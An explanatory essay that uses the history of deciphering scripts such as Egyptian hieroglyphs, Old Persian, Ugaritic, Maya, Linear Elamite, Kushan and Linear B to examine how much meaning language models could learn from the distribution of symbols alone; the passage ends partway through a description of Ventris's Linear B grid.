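# What decipherment shows about learning meaning from the distribution of symbols

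## What would it mean to learn meaning from form alone?

Decipherment means recovering the sounds or meanings of texts in an unread script or an unknown language. Jean-Jacques Barthélemy deciphered the Palmyrene alphabet of ancient Syria in 1754, Jean-François Champollion deciphered Egyptian hieroglyphs in 1822, and Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece and Crete, in 1952. Other scripts remain unread, including that of the Indus civilization, which flourished some 4,000 years ago in what is now Pakistan and northwest India. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) describes a dispute among researchers over a new AI-assisted claim to have decoded it.

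A decipherer starts from form, which is the symbols and their order without anything they stand for. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn mainly from form, since their developers train them on text. Decipherment therefore bears on how much of a language's meaning anyone could learn from the arrangement of its symbols, a question people now ask about these models.

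The linguist Emily M. Bender, a prominent critic of the idea that language models understand what they write, poses the question as a thought experiment, quoted at length in Observational Epidemiology's *Trip to the library* (2025). A person who knows neither Thai nor its script sits in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and nobody to talk to. Bender has removed every book with illustrations or writing in another language. She asks whether the person could learn to understand written Thai.

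People who hear the puzzle often suggest listing the most frequent strings and guessing that they are words like "and" or "the". This is hard because Thai puts no spaces between words. Bender adds that a reader who managed it would be drawing on knowledge of other languages and would still know little about the content of the books. Another suggestion is to look for strings that are common in one section of the library and rare elsewhere, which would sort the vocabulary by topic without revealing what the topics were. The reader could also look for a book whose layout shows that it is a translation of a familiar one, but Bender counts this as outside information. She concludes that the reader could become very good at recognizing plausible strings of Thai, and might even write something that a Thai speaker could make sense of, but would have no access to the knowledge in the library.

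Mickus (2021), in *Dictionaries and Semantic Grounding*, discusses a similar example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which an English speaker tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Mickus also thinks the attempt would fail, but allows that the learner might work out sentence structure and which characters can stand in for which definitions. That is a lot to learn about a language, so it helps to specify what would be missing.

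### Patterns, conceptual role and reference

The reader in the library might recover something like a grammar: where one word ends and the next begins, which words can fill the same slot in a sentence, and which endings go together.

The reader might also recover a word's conceptual role, which consists of what other words it implies, excludes, resembles and combines with. For example, seven words in the library appear in similar contexts and in a fixed order that starts again after the seventh. A patient reader could find them and learn a lot about how each relates to the other six.

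Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. A reader needs more than the order of those seven words to know that they name days, and which of them is today. Even in languages that people understand, words can have the same reference but different conceptual roles. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) gives an example from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. French *mouton* and English *sheep* can refer to the same animal, but their roles differ because English has a separate word, *mutton*, for the meat.

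Part of the disagreement about language models is over which of these should be called "meaning". Bender holds that a learner with no way to relate texts to anything outside language cannot start learning meaning. Sahlgren argues that, on the assumptions of the approach he describes, facts about distribution fully explain *linguistic* meaning, and he leaves reference out of that explanation. The two positions are closer than they sound, and they leave open the factual question of whether, and how far, a sufficiently detailed conceptual role would narrow down what a word refers to.

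### The distributional hypothesis

Sahlgren's approach rests on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. The linguist Zellig Harris gave it its best-known form in the 1950s: "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution." Brunila and LaViolette (2022) recount his example in *What company do words keep?*. *Oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in almost the same surroundings, while *oculist* and *lawyer* share only some of theirs. A linguist could infer from this that the first pair is closer in meaning, without asking anyone about eyes or the law.

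The method works just as well on words nobody can translate. Suppose a reader takes a few pages of an invented language and counts how often each of five words comes directly after *ko* or *na*, and directly before *lum* or *resh*.

| | after *ko* | after *na* | before *lum* | before *resh* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mip* | 9 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| *tor* | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| *sek* | 9 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| *vun* | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
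| *dal* | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

*Mip*, *tor* and *sek* follow *ko*, while *vun* and *dal* follow *na*, so there seem to be two word classes. To measure how alike two words are, the reader can treat each row as a vector, a list of coordinates, and take the cosine of the angle between two rows. This means multiplying the rows column by column, adding up the products, and dividing by the lengths of the two vectors. For *mip* and *tor*:

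(9×8 + 0×1 + 6×6 + 1×0) / (√118 × √101) ≈ 0.99

A value of 1 means that two words occur with the same neighbours in the same proportions, and 0 means that they share no neighbours. *Mip* scores 0.79 with *sek* and 0.09 with *vun*. So *mip* and *tor* are related much as *oculist* and *eye-doctor* are, *sek* is a more distant member of their class, and *vun* belongs to a different class.

None of this translates a single word. Perhaps *ko* is "the" and *na* is "will", *mip* and *tor* are "cat" and "dog", *sek* is "gate", *lum* is "sleeps" and *resh* is "creaks". Or perhaps *mip* and *tor* are "kettle" and "pot", *sek* is "wolf", *lum* is "boils" and *resh* is "howls". The counts fit both translations. More pages would add more columns, and a word for "cat" does appear near different words than a word for "kettle", but the new columns only help a reader who has something to compare them with,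 such as how English speakers write about cats and kettles.

Sahlgren points out that counts of this sort capture two kinds of relation. A high number in a cell shows that two words occur together, as *hermetically* and *sealed* do. Two similar rows show that words can replace each other, as *hungry* and *thirsty* can in "the wolf is hungry". Opposites can replace each other too, and simple distributional models have trouble telling them from synonyms. Harris knew that shared surroundings could mislead, since "bumped into a pole" can mean hitting a post or meeting a Polish person by chance.

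Textbooks usually pair Harris with the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps." Brunila and LaViolette show that the two had different kinds of company in mind. Harris wanted to describe language without using meaning or history, although even he asked native speakers to judge whether two stretches of speech sounded the same. Firth began from the "context of situation", which included the people and objects present as well as the words. Bender's library provides all the surrounding words that Harris required, but very little of the situation that Firth included.

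### How a language model learns from text

A language model's training relies on distribution on a far larger scale. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this for trillions of tokens. This lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens), which is large when the model gives the actual next tokens low probabilities. Most chatbots go through further training, and many are also trained on images, but they get most of their language from next-token prediction on text.

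The model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar tokens have embeddings that lie close together. The rows of the table above are crude embeddings with four numbers each. Real ones have hundreds or thousands, which the model learns during training. The OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives an example with 300 numbers per word in which *mayonnaise*, *ketchup* and *mustard* lie closer to one another than to *jam* or *syrup*. Older systems gave a word like *mouse* a single embedding for both the animal and the computer device. Language models start with a fixed embedding for each token and then revise it using the surrounding text, which largely separates the two meanings.

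### Scripts, languages and ciphers

The difficulty of a decipherment depends on what scholars know at the start. In *Records, Writing, and Decipherment*, Gelb sorts cases by whether scholars know the writing system and whether they know the language.

| | Known language | Unknown language |
|---|---|---|
| Known script | Phoenician words in Greek letters | Etruscan; to a large extent Linear A |
| Unknown script | Ugaritic; Linear B | the Phaistos Disk; the Indus script |

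Some scripts can be classified only in hindsight. According to the University of Cambridge's Classics faculty, when archaeologists first found Linear B, nobody could read the script or identify its language. Linear B is in the left-hand column because the language turned out to be Greek.

Linear A, an older script from Crete, shows that people can read a text aloud without understanding it. In a comment on Language Log's *Undeciphered writing systems* (2026), David Marjanović notes that most Linear A signs look enough like Linear B signs for scholars to assign them probable sounds or meanings. Most of the documents are accounts, so their general subject is clear, but the language remains a mystery. Scholars understand somewhat more of Etruscan, which people spoke in Italy before the rise of Rome. They can pronounce it and, according to Jane Adkins in Ars Technica's *What happens when you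 put AI to work deciphering lost languages?* (2026), have pieced together part of its vocabulary from short funerary inscriptions. Similarly, someone who knows the Latin alphabet but not Finnish can sound out a page of Finnish without understanding it. *Methods of Decipherment* (1975), part of the same larger paper as Gelb's classification, criticizes popular accounts for dwelling on the moment when someone finds the key and neglecting the much larger task of recovering the language afterwards.

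Deciphering a language also differs from breaking a cipher. The maker of a cipher disguises a message on purpose, which an ancient scribe had no reason to do. But the codebreaker usually knows the underlying language, can compare the frequencies of the cipher's symbols with those of letters in that language, and understands the message once the cipher is broken. Comparing frequencies goes wrong when the guess about the language is wrong. Around 1950 the German scholar Ernst Sittig matched Linear B signs to signs from ancient Cyprus, partly by frequency, on the mistaken assumption that a non-Greek language of Cyprus was related to the language of the tablets. He also had too few texts for reliable counts. According to Chadwick (1970), in *The Decipherment of Linear B*, three of the fourteen identifications Sittig regarded as certain were right.

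### Anchors

What Sittig lacked was a sound anchor, that is, information from outside the unread texts that ties signs to sounds, words or things. Adkins writes in Ars Technica that every ancient language anyone has ever deciphered needed one. There are five main kinds:

- A bilingual text, which gives the same content in a language that scholars can read. The Rosetta Stone has one text in hieroglyphs, in Demotic (another Egyptian script) and in Greek.
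- Known proper names. Names often sound similar across languages, so a single royal name can supply the sounds of several signs. As early as 1714 Leibniz recommended comparing the places where personal names occur in the two versions of a bilingual inscription.
- A known related language, which offers cognates, words that descend from the same ancestral word. Hebrew played this part for Ugaritic, the language of a Bronze Age city in Syria.
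- Pictures, numerals or objects that accompany the text. Some Linear B tablets have a picture sign for women, followed by two words with numbers of their own. Scholars guessed that the words meant "boys" and "girls", but they could not tell which was which, and Chadwick reports that the two who tried both got it wrong.
- Prior knowledge of what such texts are likely to say. If a list of small numbers ends in a word and a larger number, the word probably means "total".

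Marc Zender, an anthropologist quoted by Language Log, lists five requirements for decipherment: a known type of script, enough examples of it, a known or reconstructible language, knowledge of the culture, and a crucial clue such as a bilingual inscription. The first two concern form, and the other three are anchors or sources of them. The post suggests that better AI might make up for a missing requirement, but Marjanović replies, "I can't see how." Whether it could seems to depend on which requirement is missing. Software can help classify signs, but it can't supply more inscriptions when there are only a few short ones.

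### What decipherers bring with them

Bender removed the anchors from her imagined library one by one: the pictures, the foreign words and the recognisable translations. Decipherers have often had to work with almost no anchors, so their record is useful evidence about language models. Historians can usually list the anchors a decipherer had and see how far the work got before each one was used. This is much harder to do for a language model, because ordinary training text already contains dictionaries, translations and textbooks for language learners.

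Comparisons between decipherers and language models call for caution because every decipherer already speaks a language, an anchor that Bender could not remove. Before he looked at a single tablet, Ventris could expect the texts to have words for people and goods, and the scribes to have wanted to keep track of something. Bender herself says that a reader who picked out the Thai function words would be using knowledge that a language model lacks. A successful decipherment therefore does not prove that form was enough. Failures are hard to interpret too, because a decipherer who fails has not managed to connect the unknown signs to a language he or she already understands. A language model has no such language at the start of its training, and has to build whatever it comes to represent about words from the text.

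## What did human decipherers have besides the signs?

### Egyptian hieroglyphs

Champollion had more outside help than most later decipherers. The Rosetta Stone carries a decree that Egyptian priests issued in 196 BC in honour of King Ptolemy V, and any classical scholar could read the Greek version. Even so, Champollion's breakthrough came 23 years after the stone was discovered in 1799. Much of the hieroglyphic text had broken off, and most scholars believed that hieroglyphs stood for ideas.

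Champollion's count of the signs was one argument against that belief. He found 1,419 hieroglyphs on the stone, but fewer than 500 words in the Greek text. That was far too many signs for each to stand for a word or an idea, so some probably spelled out sounds.

Champollion used names to find out which sounds the signs represented. Scholars had suspected since the eighteenth century that the oval rings around some groups of hieroglyphs, called cartouches, enclosed royal names. The ringed group on the Rosetta Stone should therefore spell Ptolemy, and the English polymath Thomas Young had already assigned sounds to several of its signs. Champollion got a second name from an obelisk whose Greek inscription mentions Cleopatra. The signs for *p*, *o* and *l*, which come first, third and fourth in *Ptolmys*, appeared in the correct positions in *Kleopatra*, fifth, fourth and second. The sixth and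 ninth signs of Cleopatra's name were identical, as expected for its two *a*'s. The signs for *t* didn't match, so Champollion had to suppose that two signs could share a sound. He was right, but a decipherer who allows enough such exceptions can make almost any reading fit.

In September 1822 Champollion found evidence that spelling by sound wasn't just a device for writing foreign names. He saw copies of cartouches from long before Greek rule, one of which had a picture of the sun followed by a sign he couldn't yet pronounce and two *s*'s. Coptic, the language of the Egyptian church, has *re* for "sun" and *mise* for "give birth". The unknown sign also appeared on the Rosetta Stone where the Greek mentions a birthday, so he read the name as *Ra-mes-s-s*, or Ramesses. Hammer (2025), in *Decoding the lost scripts of the ancient world*, says Champollion recovered the meanings in this way,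 by sounding out words and realising that the language was the direct ancestor of Coptic. His system also worked on another long decree with a Greek translation, which archaeologists found in 1866.

### Old Persian cuneiform

Georg Friedrich Grotefend, a schoolteacher in Göttingen, had no translation to work from. In 1802 he studied copies of two short inscriptions from Persepolis, the ruined palace of the ancient Persian kings. The site had three cuneiform scripts, and no one could yet read any of them. Both inscriptions were in the simplest one. According to Livius' *Persian Alphabet*, this script has 36 signs for syllables, eight for whole words, and a slanting wedge that divides words. Earlier scholars had recognised the divider, so Grotefend could see where each word began and ended.

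Suppose a letter stands for each different word, and a stroke (′) marks a word that has changed its ending. The two inscriptions then look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| First inscription | A K g K K′ K d H s h … |
| Second inscription | B K g K K′ A′ K′ s h |

K appears repeatedly, once directly before an altered form of itself. The word that opens the first inscription appears again near the end of the second, just before K′ and *s*. The first inscription has another word, H, in the corresponding place, but no K follows it. A reader with only the signs could easily see these patterns and still not know whether the texts were prayers, laws or recipes.

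Grotefend relied on a formula that later Persian kings used in their inscriptions. About a decade earlier, the French scholar Antoine Silvestre de Sacy had used Greek translations to read inscriptions of the Sasanian kings, who ruled Persia from the third century AD. These inscriptions followed the pattern "X, great king, king of kings, son of Y". Grotefend guessed that kings some seven centuries before the Sasanians had described themselves in much the same way. If K meant "king" and *s* meant "son", the first inscription belonged to King A, son of H, and the second to King B, son of King A. According to an account on the history site Reading Hall, this gave him a grandfather who founded a dynasty without being king, and a son and grandson who were both kings.

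Grotefend could compare this family with the Persian kings that Greek historians describe. If we leave out a few who reigned for only weeks or months, the Greek record contains seven cases in which a king's son also became king:

- Cambyses, Cyrus, Cambyses
- Hystaspes, Darius, Xerxes
- Darius, Xerxes, Artaxerxes
- Xerxes, Artaxerxes, Darius II
- Artaxerxes, Darius II, Artaxerxes II
- Darius II, Artaxerxes II, Artaxerxes III
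- Artaxerxes II, Artaxerxes III, Arses

The missing K after H rules out the last five families, because the first man in each was a king. The first family passes this test, since Herodotus describes the elder Cambyses as a well-born Persian and not a king. But its grandfather and grandson have the same name, while H and B are different words, which rules that family out too. Only Hystaspes, Darius and Xerxes are left.

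The spelling offers a further check. The first king's name has seven different signs. If they are numbered 1 to 7, the second king's name runs 8 7 4 2 3 7 2. In modern transcription, the signs of Darius's name are *d-a-r-y-v-u-sh*, and putting these values into the other name gives *?-sh-y-a-r-sh-a*. The Persian form of Xerxes is *Khshayarsha*, so Darius's name gives the correct values for six of the seven signs. Grotefend had to piece together the old pronunciations from Greek, Hebrew and later Persian forms, and he misread signs 4 and 5, but the names still overlapped enough to convince him.

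Grotefend then had little more than the names and "king", and many of the values he proposed for other signs were wrong. Henry Rawlinson, a British officer serving in Persia, began from the same three names in the 1830s. According to Price's *Cuneiform Secrets Revealed*, Rawlinson tried the resulting letters in other words, whose meanings he could recognise from modern Persian, and eventually translated nearly 400 lines. Independent confirmation of Grotefend's letters came in the 1820s, when Champollion read the name of Xerxes in hieroglyphs on an alabaster vase. The vase also had an inscription in Persian cuneiform, in which Grotefend's letters gave the same name.

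The relations within the texts picked out one family from a list of candidates that came from Herodotus and other Greeks. Given that list, the mapping was identifiable, meaning that the data left only one candidate. Without it, the same two inscriptions would fit any dynasty with a commoner, his son the king and a differently named grandson.

### Ugaritic

The clay tablets of Ugarit, on the Syrian coast, were discovered in 1929. Charles Virolleaud quickly published about fifty texts, and within a year Hans Bauer in Germany, Édouard Dhorme in Jerusalem and Virolleaud himself had worked out most of the script.

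Much of this came from the signs. There were only about thirty, which suggested an alphabet. Dividers separated the words, which were very short, often three signs or fewer and sometimes just one. An alphabet without vowels would produce words like that, and speakers of Semitic languages such as Hebrew and Phoenician wrote this way. The location also made a Semitic language likely.

Virolleaud noticed that a group of signs on some bronze axes also appeared at the start of a tablet, with one extra sign in front. If the tablet was a letter and the group was a title, the extra sign could mean "to", which is *l* in Semitic languages. Bauer worked more systematically, listing the signs that seemed to serve as prefixes, as suffixes, and as words on their own. In Hebrew and its relatives, only certain consonants serve each of these functions, so the lists narrowed down the possible values of each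 sign. With a value for *l*, he could look for words such as *mlk*, "king", whose first and last letters had to come from the right lists.

Within days Bauer had values for about twenty signs. Some were wrong, and he and Dhorme corrected each other's mistakes over the following months. In 1955 excavators found a tablet on which an ancient scribe had written letters of the Ugaritic alphabet next to Babylonian syllable signs, which scholars could already pronounce. The tablet provided a held-out test of the decipherment because it had played no part in producing it.

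Bauer's lists sorted signs much as the table of *mip* and *vun* in the previous section sorted words, but Bauer could also compare his classes with those of another language. He needed neither names nor a translation, which is partly why computer scientists later chose Ugaritic to test decipherment algorithms.

### Maya

The oldest outside clue to Maya writing came from a misunderstanding. In the sixteenth century Diego de Landa, a Spanish bishop in Yucatán, asked a Maya informant to write the letters of the alphabet. The script had no alphabet, so the man wrote signs for syllables that sounded like the Spanish names of the letters. Later scholars tried to spell words with Landa's list, got nonsense, and mostly gave up on it.

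In 1952 the Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov went back to Landa's list of signs. The number of Maya signs is too large for an alphabet or a simple syllabary and too small for a script with a separate sign for every word, so he expected a mixture of syllable signs and word signs. He then looked at the surviving Maya books, where captions accompany pictures. Above a turkey he found two signs, the first of which was Landa's *cu*. The word for turkey in Yucatec, a Mayan language that people still speak, is *cutz*, so the second sign was probably *tzu*, with a silent final vowel. Above a dog he found the supposed *tzu* followed by Landa's sign for *l*, which together give *tzul*, an old Yucatec word for dog.

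The second caption is much better evidence than the first, because Knorozov chose the value *tzu* to fit the word for turkey but had no such freedom with the dog. According to an article published by the Long Now Foundation, scholars can now read 85% of Maya glyphs, and they managed this without a Rosetta Stone. Chemical evidence also confirmed one reading. An epigrapher read the label on a pot, which archaeologists had found in a Guatemalan tomb in 1984, as *kakaw*, and chemists at the Hershey chocolate company then found traces of cacao in the pot.

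Another part of the Maya decipherment made more use of distribution. In 1960 Tatiana Proskouriakoff studied the dated monuments of Piedras Negras in Guatemala. The monuments formed groups, and no group covered more years than a person might live. In each group, one glyph went with the earliest date and a second glyph with a date some years later. She concluded that the glyphs meant "was born" and "took power", and that the monuments recorded the lives of rulers. She did this without knowing how to pronounce either glyph, but she needed to read the dates, and earlier scholars had worked out the calendar partly from Landa's notes.

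### Linear Elamite

People in southern Iran used Linear Elamite from about 2300 to 1880 BC. Only about forty texts survive. *The Decipherment of Linear Elamite Writing* (Desset, Tabibzadeh and colleagues, 2022) sets out a reading of the script in thirteen steps, starting from twelve signs whose values earlier scholars had got right.

The earlier work relied on stones from the city of Susa on which King Puzur-Sušinak left inscriptions in both Linear Elamite and Akkadian, a language of Mesopotamia. The texts are not translations of each other, but they share some names. Hammer reports that in 1905 the German linguist Ferdinand Bork noticed a run of four signs that occurred twice on one stone. The Akkadian text names both the king and the god Insušinak, so the repeated signs were probably *su-ši-na-k*.

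Decipherment made little further progress until 2018, when François Desset published eight inscribed silver beakers from private collections. According to ASOR's *Iran's Linear Elamite Deciphered* (2022), the beakers' style dates them to between 2050 and 1850 BC, and the researchers used this date and the beakers' alleged place of origin to work out which rulers' names to expect. One group of signs began with the known sign *ši* and ended with the same unknown sign twice (*ši-x-y-y*). This pattern fits Šilhaha, a king of the period, and gave values for *l* and *ha*. The researchers then identified the names of the king Eparti and the god Napireša.

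After the names, the researchers matched whole phrases. Elamite kings also wrote their language in cuneiform, which scholars can pronounce and partly understand. Two cuneiform inscriptions, at least a century younger than the beakers, contain some of the same titles and prayers. The researchers could therefore compare a half-read line, *šu-t-me ša-t-me*, with cuneiform *šu-ut-me ša-at-me*, "night and day". They eventually assigned values to 72 signs, which account for 96.3% of the 1,890 sign occurrences they counted. Another 37 signs, most of which occur only once, remain unread. Deciphered scripts commonly have some unread signs. Judson, in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, reports that nearly a sixth of that script's signs still lack a secure sound value.

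Reading the signs aloud hasn't made the texts easy to understand. Elamite is an isolate, a language with no known relatives, so no related language can supply the missing vocabulary as Coptic and Hebrew did in other decipherments. Desset told Hammer that he could make sense of only a few words.

A small school tablet from Susa gives some support to the sound values. Its writer arranged the signs in a grid, with one row for *p* and another for *m*, and the vowels in the same order in both. The researchers used the tablet to assign one rare sign, but the other values came from elsewhere, and they fit the grid. The test is small because two of the signs in the *p* row have broken off.

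Some specialists are unconvinced. Michael Mäder, a linguist quoted in Qantara's *Ancient Elamite script from Iran deciphered?*, accepted only 15 signs as known and another 19 as plausible. The Oxford Assyriologist Jacob Dahl told Hammer that Desset was certainly wrong to call the script purely phonetic, and that he would expect some signs to stand for whole words. In *Proto-Elamite and Linear Elamite, a Misunderstood Relationship?*, Dahl also rejects the claim that the script descends from the much older Proto-Elamite. He thinks later scribes borrowed the shapes from old tablets they had dug up. He could well be right about this, but it wouldn't affect the sound values.

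A bigger worry is that the family that owns most of the beakers has no documents showing where they came from. Laboratory tests on 13 samples point to ancient metalwork, but they are weaker evidence about when the signs were engraved. According to ScienceAlert, Dahl also suspects that some inscriptions from another site, Konar Sandal, are forged, but the decipherment doesn't depend on those.

The best evidence against forgery is that the values from the beakers also produce Elamite names and titles on stones that archaeologists excavated at Susa more than a century ago. To produce that match, a forger working before the decipherment would have had to know how to read the script. This isn't a fully independent test, because the researchers used some of those stones to work out further values. They also set aside one inscription from the art market as a probable fake after it turned out to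 be meaningless. That was reasonable, but it removed a text that might have counted against the decipherment. On balance, the core of the syllabary looks sound, but the claim that the script had no word signs is less secure.

### The Kushan script

In the 1960s, French archaeologists recorded a boulder in Afghanistan with the unknown Kushan script of Central Asia next to two readable scripts, but decades passed before anyone could use it for decipherment. Little, writing for the History channel's website, attributes the delay partly to poor photographs and an inaccurate drawing. *A Partial Decipherment of the Unknown Kushan Script* (Bonmann, Halfmann and colleagues, 2023) covers several dozen inscriptions, most of them from between the second century BC and the third century AD.

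In 2022 archaeologists in Tajikistan found new inscriptions, one of them with a counterpart in Bactrian, an Iranian language usually written in Greek letters. The Bactrian text names the emperor Wema Taktu and calls him "king of kings". Wikipedia's *Kushan script* describes how a run of three signs, the first and last identical, matched the *t-k-t* of Taktu. The repeated sign helped in the same way as the double *ha* in Šilhaha. According to a University of Cologne press release on the news service idw, about 60% of the characters were now readable.

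Some of those readings were wrong. Bonmann and colleagues had mixed up *h* and *w*, and they mistook the language for an unknown Iranian language. In 2025 the Iranian-language specialist Nicholas Sims-Williams revised several of the signs' values and concluded that the language was Bactrian. Halfmann, Fries and colleagues (2026) accept the correction in *Bactrian in Issyk-Kushan Script*, although one of them was a leading author of the earlier paper. As far as they know, Bonmann has not accepted it.

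Halfmann and colleagues then tried the new values on a passage that had been unreadable with the old ones. A parallel text at the same site gives the year as 279 in Greek numerals. With the new values, the passage read *lusad avdad nawu*, or "two hundred, seventy, nine". Scholars knew the words for "two" and "hundred" from other Bactrian texts. They had never seen "seventy" or "nine", but could roughly predict their forms from related languages. "Seventy" lacks an expected *h* at the start, and the readers knew which number they were hoping to find. Still, another scholar independently reached largely the same reading, and wrong values would be unlikely to produce the right year. The two oldest inscriptions remain unintelligible.

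The mistake of 2023 shows a weakness of names as anchors. Languages borrow names from each other, so a decipherer who finds a king's name in a text can't infer from it which language the rest is in. The decipherer can't always be sure how the name sounded either, because speakers of different languages pronounce the same name differently.

### Did any of them manage without an anchor?

All six decipherments used anchors, as Jane Adkins claimed of ancient languages generally, though Ugaritic may be an exception if "anchor" is defined strictly. Bauer, who worked on Ugaritic, had nothing like the crucial clue on Marc Zender's list in Language Log. Desset and colleagues quote, in shortened form, the historian of decipherment Maurice Pope, who wrote that decipherments "had as their starting point the location and identification of proper names". But Bauer started from prefixes and Knorozov from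 the word for turkey, so Pope's claim doesn't fit every case.

Ugaritic was deciphered almost without an anchor, if an anchor has to be a fact about particular words in particular texts. But if a guess about which language family the texts belong to also counts, the decipherers clearly had one, and without it Bauer would have had nothing to match his lists of prefixes and suffixes against. The wider definition fits the evidence better, but it also makes the claim harder to refute, since every decipherer brings some knowledge of that kind.

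A second reason to be careful is that a decipherment is recorded as a success only when someone can check it, and the checks used anchors too: a second bilingual decree, a Babylonian spelling, cacao in a pot. So someone who worked out a correct reading from form alone would have had no way to prove it.

The anchors also form a chain, starting with Greek, which people never stopped reading. Greek translations let de Sacy read the Sasanian inscriptions, which gave Grotefend his formula. Old Persian then helped scholars read Akkadian and Elamite cuneiform, and these supplied the names and phrases for Linear Elamite.

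But the anchors were often tiny compared with what decipherers learned from them. Grotefend needed one formula and three names. Bork's repeated signs and Desset's doubled one led to dozens of others, because the same signs recur in other words, where a wrong value soon produces nonsense. Decipherers relied heavily on distributional structure, meaning which signs occur where and how often, to extend a little outside information to a whole script. Linear B is the best case for finding out how much can be learned from that structure before any outside information is available.

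The corpus sizes in the table are for the material that mattered most to each decipherment.

| Script | Main anchors | Corpus | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian hieroglyphs | Greek translation; royal names; Coptic | Rosetta Stone (1,419 signs), plus cartouches from other monuments | A second long decree with a Greek translation |
| Old Persian | Sasanian royal formula; Greek accounts of the kings; related languages | Two short inscriptions, later nearly 400 lines | Xerxes's name in hieroglyphs and cuneiform on one vase; long texts that made sense |
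| Ugaritic | Semitic languages; a guess about how letters begin | About 50 texts | Ancient list of letters with Babylonian equivalents |
| Maya | Landa's list; pictures; living Mayan languages; the calendar | A few surviving books and many monuments | Values from one caption that worked in another; cacao in a labelled pot |
| Linear Elamite | Royal names; Elamite and Akkadian texts in cuneiform | About 40 texts, 1,890 signs | School tablet with the signs in a grid; some values still in dispute |
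| Kushan | Emperor's name and titles in parallel texts; Bactrian | Several dozen inscriptions | The year 279 in a passage that earlier values couldn't read; decipherment still partial |

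## How much of Linear B was solved by distribution alone?

Ventris, an architect who studied Linear B in his spare time, had no bilingual text to help him. He recorded his work in detail, mistakes included, in twenty Work Notes that he sent to other scholars between 1950 and 1952. The notes show how far he had got before he had reliable sound values for many signs.

### Signs, lists and pictures

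Arthur Evans, the British archaeologist who excavated Knossos in Crete, began finding tablets there in 1900. Carl Blegen's American-Greek team found another 600 at Pylos, on the Greek mainland, in 1939. On the tablets, short upright strokes separate groups of two to eight signs. Other signs stand alone in front of numbers, and many are recognisable drawings of people, horses or chariots. Evans soon realised that the tablets were accounts.

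Counting the signs was hard because scribes wrote the same sign in different ways. The American scholar Emmett Bennett worked out which shapes were variants and which were separate signs. Antigone's *Cracking the Code of Linear B* (2024) considers this probably the achievement most overlooked in popular accounts. The total was just under 90, about right for a syllabary, in which each sign stands for a syllable such as *pa* or *ti*.

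The layout of the lists also helped distinguish kinds of words. A word followed by a drawing of a man and the number 1 was probably a name. A word that appeared on several tablets with larger numbers of men was more likely an occupation. Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, studied the word for "total". It had one form for men and some animals and another for women and other animals, so the language probably had grammatical gender.

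Some discoveries did not depend on pictures. The sign scholars call number 78 often appears at the end of several consecutive words in a list, but some of those words also occur without it. Ventris concluded that it meant "and", and that scribes attached it to the end of a word, like Latin *-que*.

Signs 08 and 38 are very common at the beginning of words and rare elsewhere, as one would expect of plain vowels in a syllabary. A word that starts with a vowel needs a vowel sign there, but inside a word most vowels follow a consonant and share its sign. Chadwick's example is *individual*, which would be written *i-n(i)-di-vi-du-a-l(a)*. Evans had guessed from the shape of 08, which looks like a double axe, that it marked religious words.

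### Kober's triplets

Kober concentrated on words that were almost the same. Some short words had two longer relatives, and scholars later called these sets "Kober's triplets". This is one set of that kind:

| | |
|---|---|
| Short form | 08-73-30-12 |
| Longer form | 08-73-30-41-36 |
| Longer form | 08-73-30-41-57 |

The first three signs stay the same, so the rest looks like a set of grammatical endings. The longer forms add signs to the short one, but they also change its 12 to 41. Kober proposed that this sign belongs partly to the stem and partly to the ending. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* illustrates the idea with Italian *buono* and *buona*, "good", which a syllabic script would spell *bu-o-no* and *bu-o-na*. The signs for *no* and *na* might look different, but both include the *n* of the stem. In the same way, 12 and 41 probably have the same consonant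 and different vowels.

Other triplets have 05 in the short form and 37 in the longer ones, so these two signs probably share a consonant as well. If all the words take the same endings, 12 and 05 must also share a vowel, and so must 41 and 37. The four signs fit into a small table:

| | Vowel 1 | Vowel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Consonant 1** | 37 | 05 |
| **Consonant 2** | 41 | 12 |

Kober (1948), in *The Minoan Scripts*, published a table like this of ten signs, without assigning them sounds. Wheeler, in *Charting the Unknown*, compared it with the sound values scholars now accept and found the ten signs correctly grouped. The columns turned out to represent the vowels *i* and *o*. Kober's notebook has ten more signs, which she never published, and Wheeler found their groupings much less accurate.

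Kober had to assume that the stems ended in a consonant and that the words all belonged to one declension, as groups of nouns do in Latin and Greek. Her work therefore used outside knowledge, though only general knowledge of how languages behave. She left little explanation of how she found the patterns, but *Deciphering Kober's Contribution to the Decipherment of Linear B* (Davis and Bronzo, 2023) reconstructs how she did it from her archive.

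### Ventris's grid

Kober was the first to use the grid, as Palaima (2017) points out in *Emmett L. Bennett, Jr., Michael G.F. Ventris, Alice E. Kober, Cryptanalysis, Decipherment*, though people usually associate it with Ventris. He filled in much more of it than she did. In August 1951 he listed 159 words from Pylos whose endings seemed to vary, and looked for signs that replaced each other in several of them.

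The drawings of men and women helped him find signs with the same vowel. Some words for men ended in 02, 12 or 42 where the matching words for women ended in 60, 31 or 54. Latin *bonus* and *servus* become *bona* and *serva* in the feminine. If the unknown language formed its feminines in a similar way, 02, 12 and 42 shared one vowel, and 60, 31 and 54 shared another.

Ventris also learned from scribes' corrections. One scribe began a name with sign 38 and then changed it to sign 28, which suggested that the two sounded alike. They turned out to be *e* and *i*.

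In November 1951 Ventris noticed that words ending in sign 10 all changed their endings in the same way, and that only certain signs came just before it. The simplest explanation was that this ending always followed the same vowel. He rearranged one column of the grid accordingly, and ten of the eleven signs he put there do share a vowel.

By February 1952 one part of the grid looked like this:

| | Column I | Column II | Column V |
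|---|---|---|---|
| **Row VII** | 41 | 12 | 31 |
| **Row VIII** | 30 | 52 | 06 |
| **Row IX** | 73 | 15 | 80 |
| **Row X** | | 70 | |

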